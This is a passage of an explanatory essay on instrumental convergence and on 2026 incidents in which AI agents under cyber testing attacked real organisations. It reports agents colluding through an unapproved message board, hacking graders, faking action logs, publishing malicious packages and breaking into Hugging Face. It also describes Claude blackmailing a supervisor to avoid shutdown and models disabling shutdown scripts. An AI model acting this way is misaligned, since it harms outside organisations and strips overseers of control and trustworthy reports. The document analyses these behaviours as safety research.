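Thorstad also objects to the way the theorem counts states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most goals would then favour going there. In the toy case, if the switched-off machine could display any of eight screensavers, eight of the ten end states would be forms of shutdown, and 80% of goals would favour being switched off. The natural reply is that no sensible agent would care about the screensaver. But if so, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want, which also undermines the original figure of two thirds.

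I find this objection convincing as a criticism of the theorem's application to real agents.

Still, it doesn't refute the more modest point that an agent is better off with a password if it needs one to finish its task, whatever the task is.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also assumed randomly chosen desires and asked what a rational agent would tend to do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found some tendency to keep options open, but argued that disempowering humans might close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow wrote in an online discussion that he had no idea which of these biases would prevail when they conflict. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that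 rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option gives an agent with random goals everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

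Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what such agents will do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and one kind of power lets the agent veto one of them, leaving the other two with a 50% chance each. Another kind lets it raise one outcome's chance to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other two equally will want the veto. An agent that likes only one outcome will want the boost, because it gives that outcome a 60% chance instead of 50%. To predict the choice, we need to know something about the agent's goals.

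The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. Such power would serve most goals better than most alternatives would. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about a system that could overpower everybody else, and much less informative about one that many other agents, companies and governments can resist. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's, although it tends to when they want different things.

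### Being selected by an optimiser and being one

All these arguments are about agents that pursue goals. Training selects models for their scores, but the models don't necessarily pursue high scores. Similarly, a bottle cap keeps water in because engineers selected its shape for that purpose, but the cap doesn't search for ways to keep water in.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possibilities and compares them against an objective represented inside it. Training may produce a model that does this, and the model's objective may differ from the one used in training. The paper draws an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care about food, sex and status, and who use contraception.

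Such a mismatch can arise in simple agents. Thorstad describes one that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had been rewarded for opening chests, but collecting keys had worked just as well during training. The measure already rewarded what the designers wanted, so improving it would not have fixed the problem.

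Turner came to doubt that his theorem reveals much about trained systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward is a signal that changes a model's parameters, and not necessarily something the model tries to get. Training doesn't reinforce tampering with tests if the model never tries it, even if tampering would have earned the highest score. So one can't infer a model's goals from its reward function alone.

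This weakens the link from the theorem to real models, but it doesn't remove the concern. A model that doesn't pursue its reward may pursue something else that nobody has checked, and experiments suggest that some models do learn to seek high scores from whatever grades them. The whole system can also optimise without a hidden search inside the model. For example, an agent can search in its written output by listing several plans, comparing them and trying the most promising one.

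### Would a general intelligence question an absurd command?

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, think the paperclip story contradicts itself. It describes an intelligence general enough to cope with anything, yet unable to notice that carrying out its command literally has become absurd. A chess engine never registers that a game is pointless, but it works in a closed world where the goal and the legal positions are fixed. People constantly meet unexpected situations and ask whether their plan still makes sense, an ability Archer and Suhendra regard as part of what makes intelligence general. On their account, language models continue a plot from within and can't question it, so the incidents that look like rebellion show the limits of AI's generality.

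The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, set out in Bostrom's 2012 paper, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. An agent can understand what people want without caring about it. A skilled con artist uses his understanding of his victims' wishes to cheat them. Similarly, an AI could see that its command is absurd by human standards and carry it out anyway.

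The two sides partly disagree about what "general intelligence" means. If it includes the habit of questioning one's goals, then a paperclip maximiser isn't generally intelligent, but it could still be very good at breaking into computers. However, orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, not about which ones training is likely to produce. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals.

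Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o about a version of Russell's best-known example, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. GPT-4o said it would not do this, explaining that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. The answer is good evidence that the model understood the purpose of the command, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task, when a shortcut is available and nobody is asking about ethics.

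Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip story by arguing that an over-literal system would fail in minor roles first. This argument relies on testing rather than the AI's good sense. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they agree that training an agent to maximise a single score over a long period is notoriously risky, and cite a boat-racing agent that kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. But they think such an agent would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

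They are probably right about the boat, whose failure was obvious to anyone watching. Early tests are much less likely to catch a measure that fails only under a more powerful search. In the product example with the rare fault, a trial with 100 designs would have gone well about nine times out of ten. The company could reasonably have concluded that its test worked, expanded the search to 10,000 designs and ended up with a winner no better than a design picked at random.

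## What the 2026 incidents show

In the summer of 2026, early failures came to light in the tests that two leading companies run to measure how dangerous their models are. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both found that models under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had not expected early failures to appear in such tests.

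### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of data that proves the agent got in. The instructions prohibited any other method.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It also did not monitor the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, although it monitored this in many of its training runs. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

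On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal server that agents used to install software. Other agents found it and replied, and the server became a message board. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

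The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

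OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames four patterns of misalignment: persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, reward hacking, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

The agents' persistence shows in the tasks they discussed on the message board. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many probably have no solution, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the weakness the instructions name. The agents behind the attack also used an enormous amount of reasoning, and some tried increasingly risky strategies as they went on.

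Reward hacking explains what they were looking for. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking into the target programs. Some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. They set out to fool the grader and hoped to find records at Hugging Face that would show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the grader never made that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and their days of hacking did not improve their scores.

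OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training some agents to work in teams. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that secret messaging and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common as training went on.

The agents were also bad at judging whose instructions to follow. One was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it reasoned that its instructions covered the test program, not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

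Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. This closely resembles instrumental convergence, because agents with different tasks ended up pursuing the same means. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, facing the same kind of test and the same imagined grader, so their goals were not very different to begin with, which weakens the evidence.

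A few agents refused to take part, but hundreds on the same board went on to break into a real company. One that refused wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another found that it could send email from a hijacked account and asked the group whether it could politely ask a dataset's owner for access. A fellow agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked complied.

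### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board.

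The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the grader, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for roughly 60, and the solutions or records were for roughly 30. OpenAI's summary emphasizes agents looking up answers more than these figures do. The difference is small, since an agent that wanted old records may have wanted them to study the grader, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

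Agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that were already active on the board, more than 90% joined the attack. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but might teach the others something about the grader.

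None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and did not look for one.

The agents tried to hide things, mostly from the grader. At least a fifth of them showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of which seem to have been small trials. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people. The clearest were bland, false descriptions that agents attached to malicious code they submitted to Hugging Face.

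That last finding is less certain than the message counts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident that they would have caught them.

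OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done anything worse, or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

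*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, a news story by Forlini (2026), appeared the same day and also covered what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within days it found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems, and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

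Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

All four began with an exercise like OpenAI's, in which Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation. The same outside company built the exercises. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

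| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
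| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | Decided that the internet was a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped |

The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it thought that getting an email address required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be wrong, then convinced itself that this was not the real PyPI. The site removed the package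 within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that deliberately check new software, so the harm was smaller than it might have been.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) On this account, Claude had received false information and behaved reasonably given what it believed. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model was the one that stopped by itself.

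In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm. It admitted it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said.

### Testing whether Claude was fooled

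The change of mind rests largely on resampling, in which researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, alter something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

Evidence that its target might be real mostly didn't stop the model. When researchers added such evidence just before the model committed itself to publishing the package, the proportion of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. A line stating outright that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet was more effective. With that line added, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations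 it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Mythos 5 was also capable of reading the evidence correctly. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of computer output from the run, one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, about 1% of the total. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue, which suggests it was not simply misinformed.

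Another experiment suggests that momentum played a part. The researchers inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it took three turns in between. An instruction at the start of a run that lasts many hours may therefore have much less effect than its author expects.

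The internal research model behaved best in Anthropic's July report, but resampling suggests that this may have been luck. Starting from the point where it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If the same disposition governed every decision, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

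The same model produced the most hopeful result. Its original target had shut down automatically partway through the task, and it had no approved way to give up. When researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty by giving a valid reason, it did so every time within four turns of losing the target. When it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of cases.

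Opus 4.7 made a more ordinary mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but hardly ever questioned whether the attack was authorised. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that the attack wasn't.

Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have weaknesses. The continuations start from records that already contain misbehaviour, and a model may simply continue the pattern. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the outside computers, and AI graders scored the results. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output suggested doubts that Mythos 5 never wrote down, but Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive. Comparisons between versions of the same record are the most trustworthy part, because a badly calibrated grader would affect both versions.

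Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a full simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. This is an improvement, but Mythos 5 was the worst model and an outlier, so the drop probably exaggerates the general trend. The 30% is also hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

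Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent inquiry, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its results yet. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote a separate review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report and call their review relatively lightweight.

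### A failure of containment

People disagree about what kind of failure this record shows. Kapoor and Narayanan stress the missing controls, while Nguyen and colleagues stress the managers' decisions.

A good deal of evidence supports them. OpenAI later found that giving the models ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says that its current monitoring, which has had the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents.

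According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led the company's security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software server as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board and accidentally wiped it when they had the server rebuilt. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had built a new board by the next day.

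This explains how the harm reached outsiders, but not why the models tried to get past their limits. In a third case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, so the model had no barrier to break. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The same open connection led to harm in only some runs, just as different Claude models behaved differently in the same simulation.

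Someone can accept all this and still want the companies to answer for the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models and ran the tests, so they are no less responsible if the fault lies in the training.

### An accident in a complex system

Perrow's theory of normal accidents offers another explanation, in which several modest faults combine. OpenAI's test included unsolvable tasks, a server that all the agents shared and very large reasoning budgets, and the agents had a habit of teamwork left over from training. None of these would have seemed alarming by itself. Events also moved fast. On 11 July, participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% within a day, after one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Anthropic similarly describes its review as a "blameless postmortem", which looks for weaknesses in a system instead of culprits.

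The accident theory explains the size of the Hugging Face attack well, but it explains the weeks before the attack less well. The operators at Three Mile Island could not tell what was happening inside the reactor, whereas OpenAI's security staff had correctly described the message board on 27 June. The theory was also made for machines that fail passively, as when a valve sticks, but the agents found new routes within days of OpenAI blocking the old ones.

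### A warning about systems that pursue goals

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It takes the attack as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical barriers, cooperate through unapproved channels, and do dangerous things that no person directed. Although OpenAI has an interest in presenting its failure as a lesson for everyone, its account of its own lapses is fairly candid.

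Unlike the other two, this reading explains why the agents kept going after every setback, why they sought passwords and access whatever their individual tasks were, and why Mythos 5 could write that its target might be real and then carry on.

However, the agents were not much like the relentless maximiser in Bostrom's story. Some quit, and a recent reminder, an explicit statement of fact or permission to give up was often enough to stop the Claude models. If ordinary instructions and software can make an attack a hundred times less likely, the drive behind it depends heavily on circumstances. Their goal was also narrow, since nearly everything the agents did was meant to help somebody pass a test.

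So the incidents give reason to worry about systems that pursue a task too hard, but they provide little evidence about systems with lasting goals of their own. Systems of the first kind can still do serious damage. The three explanations are also more compatible than their proponents tend to suggest. If a model tries to get past its restrictions, that is a good reason to build stronger ones, and a company that sees this happening in June and continues the test has also made an ordinary management failure.

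### Were the agents "rogue"?

Forlini's headline called the events a "rogue AI attack", and many other journalists also used the word "rogue". Archer and Suhendra reject the word because they don't think the models can rebel, and Nguyen and colleagues reject it because it helps OpenAI's defence.

A rogue trader at a bank knowingly breaks the rules, hides what he has done and usually hopes to gain by it. OpenAI's agents also seem to have broken the rules knowingly, since they often wrote that the attack was out of scope. They match the trader only partly on concealment, because they tried to deceive the grader but seldom, as far as anyone can tell, the staff. The comparison fails on motive, because the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, which is closer to cheating on an exam than to mutiny.

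"Rogue" fits the Claude models less well. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight. "Misaligned" is the better term for both companies' cases because it implies nothing about the system's intent. Neither term determines who is to blame, and regulators do fine banks for failing to supervise rogue traders.

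### No malice, no order and few safeguards

None of the agents' reasoning that the companies have published shows a wish to hurt anyone. Written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what goes on inside a model, but the agents' behavior is consistent with what they wrote. They took what seemed useful and mostly ignored whose it was, much as Hawking's engineer ignores the ants. When Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that he saw "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), he was talking about OpenAI, not its models.

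Nobody told the models to attack these organisations either, though people did tell them to hack something. The two companies differed in how clearly they specified the target. OpenAI's agents broke an explicit rule about how to complete the task. Anthropic's instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, so Claude had to decide for itself and made a poor judgment.

In every case, the testers had deliberately removed safeguards that the companies include in the versions customers use, to see what the models could do. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a released product would behave like this. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

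An event during OpenAI's training runs makes that less reassuring. On 8 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. It couldn't open the files it needed because OpenAI had blocked its internet access, so it tried to break into the software server to get online.

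## Whether harmful tendencies come from training or from use

Nobody asked the agent with the spreadsheet to attack anything, so it may have learned this behavior in training. One event can't establish that, because the blocked connection and the wording of the task may also have contributed. Experiments can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed.

To test whether a harmful tendency comes from training or from use, researchers can give the same model different instructions, or give different models the same instructions. If harm comes only from use, clearer instructions should remove it, and different models should behave alike when they get the same instructions. If training creates the tendency, it should appear in many settings and vary with the training even when the instructions stay the same.

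However, even if an instruction stops a bad behaviour, training may still have contributed to it. The instruction may only be suppressing a tendency that training produced.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model handled a company's email. Thorstad (2026) recounts the best-known case in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Claude 4 inferred from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

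*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces typical reasoning from a version in which the model's goal was to serve American interests. The model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" but chose it anyway, because being shut down would stop it from serving those interests.

Anthropic's article *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in one evaluation. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 were trained differently, and none has resorted to blackmail in the same evaluation. Instructions alone were less effective, as some models still chose blackmail after Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to their prompts.

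Critics reasonably call the scenario contrived. The emails supply a secret, a deadline and a victim, and Kutasov and colleagues themselves think Claude treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". We can't infer from the 96% figure how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

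A team at Google DeepMind found that scheming for self-preservation also depends heavily on whether prompts stress the importance of the model's goal. It fell to almost nothing without such language, which businesses hardly ever use in their prompts (Fortune, 2026). That favours the explanation from use. But researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz left such language out of their experiments, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another model. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that models learned from human writing to protect others as people do (Fortune, 2026, in a second article).

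### The dispute over shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and answered further problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

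Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt an earlier version of this experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each variant 1,000 times. It counted the model as complying only if the model immediately asked for the next problem.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
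| Shutdown takes priority over the maths, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it and its own data will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing beforehand, but the shutdown comes after the maths | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates how rebellious the model was, because in many of the other runs it tried to hand in the answers early or save them. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The researchers concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. They regard this as a risk of accidents rather than evidence of a survival drive.

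A reader objected that the model may well have recognised that staying switched on was useful, but given explicit instructions more weight. He argued that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a single task differs from a general drive to survive. The reader seems right that the theory of instrumental convergence doesn't require such a drive, since finishing the task is reason enough to stay switched on. But the researchers' practical point still holds, because a clearer instruction solved the problem in this case.

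Palisade's own attempts at clearer instructions had less consistent results. Thorstad reports that a request to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% with a more precise version, and fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future AI will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The task was harmless, it was a single study, and most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to predict disaster from the study, but it still helps show whether harmful tendencies come from training or from use. Grok 4 and GPT-5 received the same request, so the gap between 72% and 0% must come from a difference between the models.

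### Narrow training with broad effects

Comparing models from different companies can't show which part of the training made the difference. Other researchers have therefore changed the training themselves.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained chatbots on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The chatbots then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment. This effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, even though the code was equally bad. The models had apparently learned something from the deceit as well as from the code.

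Narrow training makes some of a model's answers more misaligned than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity when it read a question before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. What the model learned earlier therefore affects where misalignment appears. The researchers also varied the pace of learning in one case, but found no schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere.

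These experiments used data that researchers had chosen for its faults. In late 2025 Anthropic instead studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its products. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in situations unlike those tasks. Researchers reduced this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. This probably works because a model with permission to cheat is no longer learning to defy its developers, just as a child who bluffs at poker isn't learning to lie to their parents.

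Inoculation prompting may not fully remove misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues examined it alongside two other common fixes, mixing harmless examples into the bad data and training the model on good behaviour afterwards. After any of these fixes, a model could look safe in standard tests but still be misaligned when something in the context triggered it. For example, a model might answer normally in conversation but badly when a request resembles its faulty training data. The researchers found that such triggers can be hard to predict, so a developer may not know what to test for.

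### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning could also teach a model reward-seeking, which is more general than any particular cheat: the model works out what the grader rewards and does that. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by making what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers intended.

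The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

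Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke it if the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so it may already have been behaving as if the grader mainly rewarded finished tasks. A second scenario, in which a model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

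The researchers' earlier experiments with the same versions of o3 make it less likely that the late version had simply absorbed the documents better. Those experiments used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in a program, and also covered other pairs of authorities. The researchers measured the effect in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often the model makes a given choice. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about as much as one from 88% to 95%, which allows for the fact that rates near 100% have little room to grow. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the grader's influence relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and European law increased during training. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the effect changed much less.

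Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to pass programming exercises by altering the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one choice of programming style was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version and 86 for the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the training seems to have produced a habit broader than those cheats.

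This is the most direct evidence that ordinary training can create an unwanted tendency, but the o3 results come from one run and mostly short tasks. On two of the four main programming tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the effect did not appear when the experiment was repeated on the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, but it is still a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

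Teun van der Weij and colleagues have started to work out when training makes a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents their mathematical framework, trait selection decomposition, for measuring which pressures in training have this effect. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

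Suppose training reinforces 100,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. It can reinforce a trick at most 10,000 times if the trick works on only one kind. With a thousand kinds of task, that limit falls to 100. But working out what the grader will check may help with every kind, so training could reinforce that habit up to 100,000 times however many kinds there are.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model. Even if a model seldom reasons about reward at first, such reasoning can dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer the reasoning is at first, the more varied the tasks must be. If that holds for real models, developers who add new kinds of tasks to make a model more capable may also make it more likely to seek reward, even if no task teaches anything bad.

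### Training the tendency away

If training can create a harmful tendency, better training might remove it. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail: that its safety training had accidentally encouraged it, that the behaviour had carried over from other training, or that the safety training had not covered such situations. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. They think that in the blackmail scenario the model fell back on behaving like the AIs in the text it was trained on, many of them from science fiction.

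Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character of Claude. Stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

The researchers then compared several kinds of training, using three scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage of research or framing somebody for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

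Training on conversations in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a *user* facing a dilemma worked at least as well, with about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of temptation examples. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with suitable stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

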